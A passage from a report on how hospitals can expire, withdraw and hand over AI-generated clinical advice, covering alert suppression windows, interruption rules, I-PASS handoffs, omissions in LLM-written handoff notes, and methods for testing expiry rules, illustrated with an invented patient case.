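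Wong and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated an 8-hour window for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Their threshold caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Among patients who did not develop sepsis in the next four hours, 3 to 7 percent of scores were also above it. If each patient is scored 96 times a day, that is roughly three to seven high scores per patient each day, or 90 to 200 on a ward of 30.

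The silent window substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. If each high score is counted separately, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Of the patients the model flagged at least once, 13 to 26 percent had sepsis. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, when a silent window helps least because nearly every alert is a patient's first.

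### Windows in a children's intensive care unit

Two 2026 studies of the P-WIN model report alert numbers in more detail. The model predicts emergencies in the intensive care unit of about 100 beds at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. An emergency here means a child needs resuscitation, a heart-lung machine, an emergency injection of epinephrine or an unplanned breathing tube.

Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, ran the model on records from 2021 and 2022. With hourly predictions and a 12-hour window, it produced 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten per 12-hour shift for the whole unit, at the threshold where an alert preceded 80 percent of emergencies. The alerts came a median of 10 hours before the emergency.

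The researchers also simulated a 24-hour window and no window. For a child whose risk stays above the threshold all day, hourly predictions would produce 24 alerts without a window, two with a 12-hour window and one with a 24-hour window. When the model made predictions only every 12 hours, the 12-hour window had no effect because the alerts were already that far apart.

This test favors long windows because it counted an emergency as predicted if any alert came in the previous 24 hours. An alert from the night before scored as well as one from an hour before, but a nurse who checked the child after the earlier alert and found nothing wrong might consider it a false alarm.

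A better model reduced the alerts without a longer window. The unit's existing tool, based on fixed rules, gave a warning before 38 percent of emergencies and produced 0.10 alerts per patient-day. P-WIN produced 0.03 alerts per patient-day when set to catch the same share. The older tool was only 1.6 times worse when measured by flagged admissions per correctly flagged admission. That measure counts a child with ten false alarms the same as a child with one, so a hospital comparing models should ask for alerts per patient-day.

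*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) then ran the model live for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. The model made a prediction every 30 minutes, again with a 12-hour window. It caught 73 percent of 99 emergencies between 1 and 24 hours ahead and produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, almost exactly the rate expected from the older records. Only 4 percent of the alerts came between 1 and 24 hours before an emergency.

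In 24 of the 62 admissions with an emergency, the first alert came more than a day ahead. Some children triggered an alert almost every 12 hours, as often as the window allowed, for the three days before their emergency. The later alerts repeated the same message without showing staff whether anything had changed.

Tweedy and colleagues say that 4 percent may be too low for alerts that interrupt people's work. They suggest using lower scores in passive displays or in the unit's existing 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. team meetings, and sending active alerts only for the children at highest risk. Because the run was silent, it could not show how staff would respond to either approach.

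### Letting real worsening through

A silent window can also block the most important alert. Suppose a patient's sepsis score passes a threshold of 40 at 8 a.m., and the nurse checks and finds nothing alarming. By 11 a.m. the score is 66, but an 8-hour window blocks any new alert until 4 p.m. Epic's model was typically only a few hours ahead of clinicians, so a five-hour delay could use up most or all of that lead.

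The answer is an exception for a rise in severity. Let *s* be the score now and *s*₀ the score at the last alert, with *t* and *t*₀ the matching times. For a threshold θ, a window *W* and a margin δ, the system sends an alert if

*s* ≥ θ, and either *t* − *t*₀ ≥ *W* or *s* ≥ *s*₀ + δ

The table applies this to invented scores, with a threshold of 40, an 8-hour window and a margin of 20. Each alert starts a new window.

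| Time | Score | Window only | Window with exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 45 | Alert | Alert |
| 9 a.m. | 48 | Silent | Silent |
| 11 a.m. | 66 | Silent | Alert |
| 1 p.m. | 70 | Silent | Silent |
| 2 p.m. | 88 | Silent | Alert |
| 4 p.m. | 90 | Alert | Silent |

The exception adds one alert over the day, and the first alert about the worsening comes five hours earlier. It can't cause a flood of alerts, because a score that starts at 40 and can't go above 100 can rise by 20 only three times before the window ends. As with the potassium margin, the software has to compare each score with the one that triggered the last alert, not with the previous reading.

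Neither the Epic simulation nor the P-WIN studies included an exception like this, so nobody has measured how many extra alerts it would send in practice. If the margin is too small, ordinary fluctuations would trigger alerts. A hospital can find a reasonable margin by replaying its own past scores.

The eight-hour window for silencing alerts should apply to only one piece of advice, so that a potassium message can't block a culture report. The window should begin when someone responds to the alert. If it begins when the software sends the alert, and nobody reads it, alerts stop for eight hours even though nobody has checked on the patient.

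### How aircraft systems change their advice

Airliners have a similar problem on a scale of seconds. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and recalculates the danger about once a second. It gives two levels of warning. A *traffic advisory*, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory*, typically 15 to 35 seconds before, gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

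The pilots don't hear the result of every calculation. If the instruction is still right a second later, it stays in force. When the danger has passed, a voice announces "clear of conflict", because pilots who have left their assigned altitude need to know they can return to it. When a traffic advisory ends without leading to an instruction, the display changes without an announcement, because the pilots have no maneuver to undo.

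Reversing an instruction, for example from "climb" to "descend", is risky because the aircraft is already moving the other way and the pilots need time to respond, but failing to reverse it can be worse. In July 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, had instructed it to climb, but its crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The cargo jet was also descending, as its TCAS had instructed, and neither system reversed its advice. A later version of TCAS is better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its instruction and at reversing the other aircraft's instruction.

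ACAS X, the newer family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, makes this tradeoff explicit. Its designers assign a very high cost to a near collision and much smaller costs to giving an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected cost in each situation. If *s* is the situation and *a* a possible action, the lowest expected cost from *s* onward is

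*J*(*s*) = minimum over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

*C* is the immediate cost of the action, and the sum is the average future cost over the situations *s*′ that might follow, weighted by their probabilities *P*. The situation includes the pilots' current instruction, so the same positions and speeds can lead to different advice if that instruction differs. With invented costs of 10,000 for a collision and 50 for a reversal, reversing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than half a percentage point.

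Hospitals can't copy the calculation used in aircraft collision avoidance, because nobody can predict a patient's next day as well as engineers can predict an aircraft's next 30 seconds. Pilots also train to obey a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend) at once and seldom get one, while a nurse may see several alerts in a shift. But a hospital system can still apply a penalty for each change of advice when choosing what to recommend, and keep a record of what staff have already been told to do.

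### When to interrupt

Suppose new information has changed a recommendation. Let *i* be the cost of interrupting someone, *d* the harm avoided if that person finds out now and not at the next routine look at the chart, and *q* the chance that the message is right and the person can act on it. An interruption is worthwhile if

*qd* > *i*

If an alert is right one time in 25, as P-WIN's are, the harm avoided by a correct alert must be more than 25 times the harm done by each interruption. An alert for a possible cardiac arrest may well meet that test, but few alerts about changes in drug advice would. For a laboratory report of resistant bacteria, *q* is close to 1 if the message goes to a doctor who can change the prescription, and close to 0 if it goes to a ward nurse after the patient has gone home.

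The harm done by an interruption, *i*, varies. If the results from New York reflect cause and effect, each extra message makes people less likely to act on the others, so an interruption does more harm on a ward that already gets many. It probably also does more harm while a nurse is preparing drugs.

Most hospitals couldn't put exact numbers on these quantities, but they can usually answer three questions: whether anyone has acted on the old advice, how much harm a delay would do, and who can still change the outcome. The table lists responses based on the answers, though no trial has tested this approach.

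| Has anyone acted on the old advice? | Harm if the news waits | Who can still act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, and nobody has read it | None | Nobody needs to | Silent withdrawal |
| No, but someone has read or copied it | Small | The person who read it | Withdrawal with a passive notice |
| No, but someone is about to | Serious | The person signing the order or giving the dose | Interruption at that moment |
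| Yes, and the treatment can wait for a review | Small for some hours | The owner of the advice | Passive notice with a deadline |
| Yes, and harm is building up | Serious | One person able to change the treatment, then a backup | Interruption |
| Yes, and it is too late to undo | None, unless the patient needs watching | Whoever is monitoring the patient | Passive notice, or an interruption if the monitoring is urgent |

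Withdrawing advice silently is safe only if the software can confirm that nobody has seen it. Health records log who opens which note, but they don't show whether a doctor remembers the advice from a ward round or has it on a printed list. If it is unclear whether anyone has seen the advice, the software should send the passive notice.

A passive notice becomes an interruption if the owner has not answered it by the deadline. This lets most changes wait for a convenient moment, but not indefinitely.

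### Advice A and advice B

By the time advice A lapses on day 2, the doctor has already acted on it by withholding spironolactone from the invented patient. A few more hours without the drug will do the patient little harm, so the software withdraws the advice and sends the advice's owner a passive notice to decide whether to restart the drug, with a deadline before she goes home. If a doctor starts to write the discharge order before that decision is made, the software interrupts, because this is the last easy chance to make it.

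For advice B, the response depends on what the urine culture shows on day 4.

| Culture result | Effect on advice B | Harm if the news waits | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that the antibiotic kills | Still right | None | No message; the result goes into the record |
| No bacteria | Needs a review, since she may not need the drug | A few unnecessary doses | Passive notice to Dr. Reyes, due the same day |
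| Bacteria resistant to the antibiotic | Stale | The infection may spread while she takes a drug that isn't working | Interruption to Dr. Reyes, then to Dr. Lund if she doesn't respond |

In the story the bacteria are resistant, so the software interrupts Dr. Reyes. An email alone would be risky, because the email trials had mixed results. The message should include the result, the drug and the fact that the patient has gone home, so that Dr. Reyes knows, without opening the chart, that she needs to phone the patient.

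## Passing advice on when staff or settings change

Telling Dr. Reyes about the resistant bacteria helps only if she is still the right person to tell. If a ward's doctors change every 12 hours, the hypothetical patient is handed over about six times by day 3, and again when she goes home that day. Each new doctor takes over advice that someone else requested.

A doctor who read advice A on day 0 knew that it was based on one potassium reading and that another was due in the morning. By the second night, the handoff sheet may contain only "hold spironolactone". The doctor on duty can't tell from this how old the advice is, how sure anyone was, or what would make it invalid. Software might correctly withdraw the advice that night but notify only the day 0 doctor, who is asleep at home, so the withdrawal would have no effect.

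### The I-PASS program

Hospitals were trying to improve handoffs long before AI systems gave advice. The best-tested method is I-PASS, which was designed for residents (doctors in training) handing over patients at the end of a shift. Its letters stand for the five things each handoff should contain: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and a synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor sums up what they have been told.

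Amy Starmer, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues first tested the I-PASS handoff program on a large scale in nine children's hospitals, with 10,740 admissions (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended it to 32 hospitals, about half of which used it for adult patients (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023).

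| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine hospitals, per 100 admissions* | | |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that caused harm) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| *32 hospitals, reports per resident per year* | | |
| Major harm from a poor handoff | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Minor harm from a poor handoff | 17.5 | 9.3 |

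In the nine hospitals, this amounts to one fewer error for every 18 admissions and one fewer harmful error for every 71. Residents still spent about two and a half minutes on each patient. In the 32 hospitals, reports of both major and minor harm fell by 47 percent.

Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements in care over those years may explain part of the gain. The rate of unpreventable events stayed nearly constant, which suggests that patients had not simply become healthier. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine original sites.

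The evidence from the 32 hospitals is weaker because it came from resident surveys with a 59 percent response rate, and the residents knew about the program. The organizers also picked these hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support, and gave them outside coaches. Several investigators hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training. They founded the company after designing the study, and a separate team of statisticians analyzed the data.

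A Swiss hospital has since tried I-PASS on an adult ward, using chart reviews to count harm among 694 patients. ISRCTN's *Improving patient safety through standardised handoff in internal medicine* (2024), the study's registry entry, gives a completion date of September 2024 but no results. In November 2026 the investigators changed the main outcome from all adverse events to preventable ones, and making the change that late will make any positive result less convincing.

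### If this happens, do that

A contingency plan is a trigger that a person carries out. Like a software rule, it has an event, a condition and an action. Barker's *High Quality Handovers*, a guide for doctors at Vanderbilt, gives an example for the night shift. At 9 p.m., the doctor checks the patient's fluid balance. If the patient has passed less than two liters of urine, the doctor gives 160 milligrams of intravenous furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys shed water. Barker also tells the outgoing doctor to make sure the night doctor can carry out the plan, for instance by checking that the patient has a reliable intravenous line.

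Such a plan can become outdated. If the patient's blood pressure has collapsed by 9 p.m., low urine output may mean the patient needs fluid, and furosemide would make the patient worse. The plan also depends on a busy doctor remembering to check. Software can track the time more reliably, but only a person can examine the patient and see that the plan no longer fits.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of contingency plans on patients. In the 32 hospitals, the share of written handoffs that usually or always contained good if/then plans rose from 24 to 73 percent. But the other parts of the handoff improved at the same time, and the program also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so these results don't show how much the plans contributed.

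The closest attempt is *Examining the Impact of a Standardized Contingency Template* (Moolchandani, Chuang and Saito, 2023), which studied a contingency template added to the handoff tool at UCLA. Before the change, residents considered written plans helpful 78 percent of the time but thorough only 56 percent of the time. The study measured residents' opinions, not harm to patients, and the follow-up survey was still under way at the time of the report. Only about 13 percent of the night-shift residents answered the first survey.

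Staff may also stop writing the plans. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* describes a surgical service where handoffs improved overall but staff used the contingency field less over time. The researchers suggest that residents were unfamiliar with the term, or that most of their patients were too stable to need a plan. They saw no notable change in clinical outcomes, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

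### What AI-written handoffs leave out

Language models now write some of these documents. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that drafts nurses' handover documents at several hospitals in Taiwan.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written and physician-written notes for 50 patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians scored each note from 1 to 5. The AI notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the physicians' notes.

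The raters found no life-threatening problems, even assuming nobody would correct the notes. But in 8.7 percent of ratings they judged that missing information in an AI note could put the patient at significant risk, and in 7.3 percent that faulty reasoning could. They judged no physician's note to pose that risk for either reason. Invented facts were rare and mostly harmless.

The three raters had helped build the system, and its main language model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, is small and old. But one part of the design is still worth copying: fixed rules took laboratory results, vital signs and drug orders straight from the record, and the language model wrote only the narrative.

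Later studies also find more omissions than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into Epic. They reported missing information 46 times and errors or inventions 5 times. The tool used a GPT-4 model from 2023 that could read only a few notes at once, which explains some of the gaps. Kahl and colleagues also cite a study of 100 emergency department summaries, 47 percent of which left out relevant information. They point out that missing facts are harder for readers to notice than false ones.

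Doctors also leave information out of discharge notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports omissions in 6 of 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on those six cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes lacked the same item the AI draft had omitted. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* is a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs of summaries, in which blinded clinicians rated the AI versions slightly less complete but about equally correct.

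Most such comparisons would miss stale advice, because reviewers check a summary against the chart it came from. A faithful summary of yesterday's note passes even if the patient has changed since. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, mention an early trial of inpatient summaries in which users liked the quality but asked for a cross-check against the patient's current state. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists invented values, confused dates and misread task status as the three main kinds of error. If a summary says a planned blood test has already been done, nobody might order it.

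The timing of a draft can cause the same problem even if the model makes no mistake. In a ten-week Stanford pilot that epocrates describes, the system emailed draft summaries to senior doctors overnight. The researchers concluded that such systems may carry minimal safety risk. But a draft from the night before day 2 could not include the invented patient's new potassium of 4.6, so a doctor who used it on the afternoon of day 2 without checking would pass on advice A with a reason that no longer applied.

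### Doubts that turn into facts

Summaries can also make advice sound more certain than it was. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three language models write handoff summaries of 1,200 clinical documents. The documents contained 9,184 phrases showing how sure the writer was about a finding, such as "no evidence of", "possible" and "rule out".

| | Plain instruction | Instruction to preserve doubts |
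|---|---|---|
| Findings that appeared in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of these, findings with the original level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Of these, findings that became definite statements | 38–42% | 24–29% |

Some loss is reasonable, because a summary should leave out minor findings. The percentages are approximate because software extracted the phrases, and reviewers judged 82 percent of a sample correct. About a third of the phrases were firm negatives, so the percentages cover more than doubtful findings. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may do better.

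When Du and colleagues directly asked the Gemini model how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78 percent of the time. So it could often recognize doubts that it might drop while summarizing. A separate check of the finished summary against its source might catch some of these omissions.

Repeated handoffs make the problem worse. If each rewrite kept 60 percent of the doubts, and the losses were independent, only 22 percent would remain after three rewrites. "Presumed urinary infection, culture pending" could become "urinary infection, on antibiotics" well before the patient goes home.

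### Copied advice

Copying and pasting can also remove the condition and time limit from a piece of advice. Suppose the AI system displays advice to withhold spironolactone with both, and a doctor copies only "withhold spironolactone" into a progress note. The words now appear under the doctor's name, with that day's date, and look like the doctor's own conclusion. The AI system has no link to the copied words, so it can't remove them when the advice lapses.

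The next morning, another doctor starts a new note by copying the old one, and the instruction gets a new date without a new blood test. By day 3, an AI system preparing the discharge summary may find the instruction in notes by three doctors. It could easily treat them as three separate opinions, though all three came from one AI answer on day 0.

Asking doctors to review AI text before they sign it doesn't fully solve this. One risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports on a test with 100 hospital admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. The test used only ten residents, who worked under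 time pressure, according to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), but time pressure is normal at a handoff.

It is better to insert AI advice into notes as a linked item that shows its source and time limit and updates everywhere when the software withdraws the advice. When someone copies the advice as plain text, the copy button can include the condition the advice depends on and its time limit. A doctor who has checked the advice and agrees with it can record a new decision, with its own date and reason. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on AI advice.

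### How to hand advice over

Shortly before the handoff, while the outgoing doctor is there to answer questions, the software should re-evaluate every recommendation still in force. It can withdraw advice that has lapsed, so the next doctor never receives it. At two and a half minutes per patient, residents don't have time to discuss every recommendation, but they can discuss the ones that may change during the next shift and leave the others in writing.

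When the setting changes, the hospital also has to check the triggers. On the ward, nurses take the patient's temperature and enter it in the record, so software can respond to a new fever. At home nobody does this. For each trigger, the hospital has to decide who will now notice the event, and often that will be the patient.

The advice should then be passed on with its conditions, doubts and time limit. Software can copy these word for word from the dependency record instead of having a language model summarize them. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 13 half-finished tasks in a simulated workplace. The system turned computer logs and the outgoing worker's report into one structured list, resolved outdated and conflicting entries, and only then had a language model write the handover. It passed on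 about as much useful information as a model given the same material directly, and much less misinformation.

The tasks were not clinical, and nobody tried to resume a task from the reports. Bishop and colleagues also found that the workers' own reports contained much advice on strategy that the logs lacked. The outgoing doctor should therefore be able to add notes to the structured record, for example that the patient tends to play down her symptoms.

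Responsibility should move only when the receiver accepts it. In a conversation, the receiver can do this in the synthesis step of I-PASS, and the share of good syntheses in the 32 hospitals rose from 31 to 83 percent. A discharge summary involves no conversation, so the receiving doctor has to confirm in some other way, and the sender stays responsible until then. A hospital also shouldn't transfer responsibility for a pending result to a doctor its software can't reach, such as the out-of-network family doctors in the Boston email trial.

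Once the receiver accepts the handoff, later notices have to go to them. The software should therefore look up the current owner each time it sends a notice, not use the name stored when the AI gave the advice. Unanswered notices should also move to the receiver, as should any alert that a silent window is holding back, because the receiver has never seen it. The software should also show the receiver anything that has changed since the sender wrote the handoff.

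### Advice B on day 3

At 1 p.m. on day 3, Dr. Reyes writes the discharge order, and the software re-evaluates advice B. The patient has no fever, her kidney function is stable and nobody has recorded a new allergy. The report on antibiotic sensitivities is still pending. Advice B still holds, so the software prepares this handoff for Dr. Hale, the invented patient's family doctor:

> **The patient should continue her current antibiotic until the culture report arrives.** The hospital's AI system gave this advice on day 0. Dr. Reyes reviewed it on day 3, and it was last checked at 1 p.m. that day. Staff should not rely on it after the end of day 4 without the report, and should call the laboratory if the report has not arrived by then. We chose this antibiotic before anyone could test it against her bacteria, which may be resistant. If they are, staff should phone her at once and change the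 antibiotic. If the antibiotic kills them, she should finish the planned course. If she develops a fever, back pain or vomiting, staff should see her the same day without waiting for the report. If she develops a rash or swelling, they should stop the antibiotic and assess her urgently. Dr. Reyes will act on the report, with Dr. Lund as backup. Dr. Hale has not taken over this result.

The patient gets a shorter version in plain language, with the warning symptoms and a phone number that someone answers at night. Dr. Reyes is working on day 4. If she were off that day, she would have to hand the result to Dr. Lund and get Dr. Lund's acceptance before leaving on day 3.

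Dr. Hale reads the handoff on the morning of day 4 and offers to take over. The hospital's software can't reach her practice's record system, so the result stays with Dr. Reyes. When Dr. Reyes changes the antibiotic that afternoon, Dr. Hale's copy of the day 3 handoff still recommends the old drug, so Dr. Reyes sends her a replacement and calls the practice to confirm that someone has read it.

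## Testing the rules before and after use

Dr. Reyes learned about the resistant bacteria in time because every rule in the invented example worked. On a real ward, the laboratory might rename a test so that a trigger no longer matches it, or staff might ignore a time limit because it is too short. A hospital can look for such faults in the written rules and in old records before any patient depends on them, and it has to keep looking once the rules are in use.

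### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Advice stale when read or acted on | Readings (or actions) at which the advice was stale, divided by all readings (or actions) |
| Delay to withdrawal | Time from when the new information reaches the record until the software has withdrawn the advice everywhere |
| Valid advice wrongly withdrawn | Recommendations withdrawn while still right, divided by all recommendations that stayed right |
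| Interruptions per patient-day | Interruptive alerts about changed advice, divided by the total days that patients spent on the ward |
| Harm from lapsed advice | Injuries that reviewers trace to stale advice, or to a valid warning that had expired, per 1,000 patients |

The first measure counts readings because staff don't read advice at an even rate. Suppose a recommendation is right for 20 hours and stale for the next four, and staff read it once in the first hour and nine times at hour 22. It is stale for only 17 percent of the day, but for 90 percent of the times staff read it.

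Counting actions can hide the harm from standing advice. The doctor acted on advice A on day 0, when it was right, so this count would miss all the time the patient then spent without spironolactone. For such advice, the hospital should count the days that patients spend under stale advice. It should also record how long someone takes to make the new decision, because the drug could stay off for months even if the software withdrew advice A within a minute.

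The average delay in withdrawing stale advice is misleading if it leaves out advice that the software never withdrew. Treating those cases as censored, as in a survival curve, keeps them in the figures.

The rate of wrongful withdrawals can differ greatly depending on whether it is a share of valid recommendations or of all withdrawals. Suppose that of 1,000 recommendations about a slow-changing matter, 50 lapse and 950 stay valid. If the software withdraws 48 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, it has wrongly withdrawn only 10 percent of the valid advice, but two-thirds of its withdrawals are mistakes, so staff who see them will soon stop believing them.

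A hospital has to consider the measures together, because software that withdrew every recommendation after ten minutes would be useless even though it would leave almost no stale advice.

If the hospital uses its own triggers to judge whether each recommendation in a sample was stale, it will find very little stale advice, because advice that lapsed for a reason the triggers don't cover will count as valid. A better test is to show clinicians the chart as it stood when a colleague read the advice, hide the software's verdict, and ask what they would recommend. With 200 readings, a stale share of 15 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 20 percent. That is precise enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but distinguishing 15 percent from 13 would take about 4,700 readings under each policy.

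### Comparing policies on paper

The easiest test is a calculation. The illustrative example below uses the rate estimated from the Dutch potassium alerts, 0.58 lapses a day, and assumes that someone reads the advice at a random moment in a three-day stay.

| Policy | Stale when read | Scheduled checks per stay | Changes found per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-check | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| Daily check | 24% | 3 | 1.3 |
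| Check every 14 hours | 15% | 5 | 1.4 |
| Daily check, plus triggers that catch half of relevant changes | 13% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Daily check, plus triggers that catch 90% | 3% | 3 | 1.7 |

The stale shares come from the freshness formula used earlier to set time limits. With no re-check, the interval is the whole stay, so the share still right is (1 − e^(−1.74))/1.74, or 47 percent. With triggers, the formula includes only the lapses they miss, which is 0.29 a day if they catch half.

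Triggers that catch only half of the changes do little better than a check every 14 hours. They also need the daily check as a backup. Without it, the stale share would be 8 percent with the better triggers and 33 percent with the worse ones, because a missed change would go undetected until the patient went home.

The last column shows why software can check advice often without messaging staff often. If it rechecked one recommendation every 15 minutes, it would run 288 checks in three days and find only about 1.7 changes. On a ward of 30 patients with one such recommendation each, that is about 17 changes a day, and staff can ignore all the other checks.

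Even 17 changes a day would be too many interruptions, so most of these changes should not interrupt anyone. They amount to 0.58 per patient-day for only one kind of advice, nearly three times the alert rate of the P-WIN model in Philadelphia.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Advice lapses at a constant rate, and each replacement lapses at the same rate as the original.
- A lapse begins when the new information reaches the record.
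- Every check sees that information and gives the right answer.
- Triggers act at once, and the changes they miss are a random selection.
- People are equally likely to read the advice at any hour.

The assumption that recommendations lapse at a constant rate matters a lot on a ward where results arrive in batches. Suppose every lapse comes with the 7 a.m. blood results, and 44 percent of recommendations lapse each morning. A daily check at 8 a.m. would leave advice stale about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for a check at 6 a.m. A hospital can gain more by moving its daily check to just after the results arrive than by adding a poorly timed second check.

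Assuming that every check gives the right answer also makes the best policies look better than they are. If the model made mistakes in 5 percent of its answers, roughly 5 percent of the advice in force would be wrong for that reason, more than the 3 percent that had gone out of date. Improving the triggers further would then achieve little.

### Replaying old records

The hospital next runs the rules on the records of past patients. The software goes through each stay in chronological order, gives its advice, applies its checks and triggers, and logs each time it would have withdrawn advice or sent a message. Because every policy runs on the same patients, the hospital can compare dozens of time limits and margins in a few days.

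The replay has to release each fact at the time it became available. Laboratory systems often file a culture result under the date the nurse took the sample. A replay that used this date would give the software the invented patient's result on day 0, four days before anyone could have known it, and the software would never give advice B. Corrected reports cause a similar error if the database keeps only the final version.

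A language model's training data may also include information from after the period under study. If the hospital replays patient stays from 2025 with a model trained on the 2026 heart failure guidelines, some advice will seem to become outdated, or to stay valid, because of guidance that didn't exist at the time.

If a hospital compares dozens of policies on one set of patients, the best policy's results will overstate how well it will do later, because part of its lead will be luck. The hospital should pick the policy using one year's records and report its results on a later year. It can also insert paired harmful and harmless changes into copies of the records, as Zheng and colleagues did with databases, to test the policy on events too rare to appear in the originals.

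A replay can estimate the stale share, the delay and the number of messages, but it can't show what people would have done with a message. Suppose the software sends a doctor a message at noon on day 2 that advice A has lapsed. A real doctor might restart spironolactone, which would change the patient's potassium on day 3. But the replay still uses the old day 3 reading, which comes from a patient who never restarted the drug. A replay becomes less realistic the further it runs past the first message that someone would have acted on.

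### Running beside normal care

In a silent run, the software runs on current patients' data but shows staff nothing. This tests the live connections, which a replay can't do. A result may reach the database in seconds but take an hour to reach the AI system, or a network fault may drop a message. A quick check is to compare the live message rate with the rate from the replay. P-WIN's two rates were almost identical, which suggests that its live data resembled the data its developers had used.

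A silent run also records how often advice lapses under ordinary care, but it can't show whether staff would notice, trust or resent a withdrawal. It also can't directly measure how much advice was stale when read, because nobody reads it. The hospital can estimate this from the times when staff opened other notes about the same patients.

Software that has no failures in a test may still fail in use. If it correctly withdraws all of the first 300 recommendations that lapse, the true rate of missed withdrawals could still be as high as about 1 percent. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases to approximate the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

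The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if the silent software finds a real danger. If it detects a resistant culture that nobody has acted on, leaving the patient on the wrong antibiotic to protect the experiment would be indefensible. A clinician outside the ward team can review such cases each day and step in, and the hospital should count each intervention in its results.

### Comparing wards or periods

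Only a comparison in real use can show whether the rules help patients. The simplest version compares the months before the rules with the months after. Its weakness, as in the sepsis alert and I-PASS studies, is that care may have been improving anyway. For example, a new laboratory machine that reported cultures a day sooner would make any expiry rules introduced at the same time look effective.

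Comparing wards over the same months removes that problem, but wards treat different patients, and a doctor who works on wards with and without the rules may carry habits from one to the other. Choosing at random which wards get the rules makes the comparison fairer. If every ward will eventually get them, the hospital can randomize the order instead and compare the wards that have started with those still waiting.

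Both groups should use the same AI system and differ only in whether the expiry rules are applied. Otherwise the study could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having AI advice. On the comparison wards, the software can run the rules without showing staff the results, so that the hospital knows which advice would have expired there.

A few large wards provide less information than their patient numbers suggest, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines. For wards of *m* patients each, statisticians divide the total number of patients by

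1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With eight wards of 500 patients and a ρ of only 0.01, the 4,000 patients are worth about 670 independent ones. Adding wards therefore helps more than extending the study on the same wards.

Harm is the hardest outcome to study. If lapsed advice injures one patient in 1,000 and the rules halve that rate, a study would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more after allowing for patients who share wards. Showing that the share of stale advice had fallen from 24 to 13 percent would take about 190 readings in each group. Most hospitals will therefore be able to measure stale advice but not injuries, and will have to infer a reduction in injuries from a reduction in stale advice. That inference is strong when the advice missed a culture showing resistance, and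 weak when it missed a vitamin level. Reviewers should still examine every suspected injury, since a single case can reveal a missing trigger.

### Signs of failure in daily use

Rules that passed these tests can fail later if the laboratory changes its codes, the vendor updates the model, or staff find ways around the system. Four patterns in the logs are worth watching for.

**Clinicians re-run the tool by habit.** If doctors ask for new advice before every decision, they probably don't trust the time limit on the screen. A language model may change its answer for no reason, so a doctor who asks three times can pick the answer they prefer. Sometimes, though, a doctor asks again because they have seen something at the bedside that isn't in the record yet. The hospital can count the repeat requests made when nothing in the chart had changed and ask a few of the doctors why they made them.

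**Withdrawals come in bursts after routine tests.** Some bunching is normal, because some advice rightly lapses when the morning results arrive. But it is a warning sign if the software withdraws advice at 7 a.m. and gives it again, unchanged, an hour later. This usually means that a version check is withdrawing advice when it should only start a re-evaluation, or that the two thresholds are too close together. A burst across many wards at once may instead come from a faulty laboratory machine that has shifted everyone's potassium readings.

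When staff act on advice after it has expired, the hospital should check how much of it was still right. If nearly all of it was, the time limit is too short and staff have learned to ignore it. If much of it was wrong, staff may be working from copied text or printed lists that don't show the limit, or they may have no quick way to get the advice rechecked.

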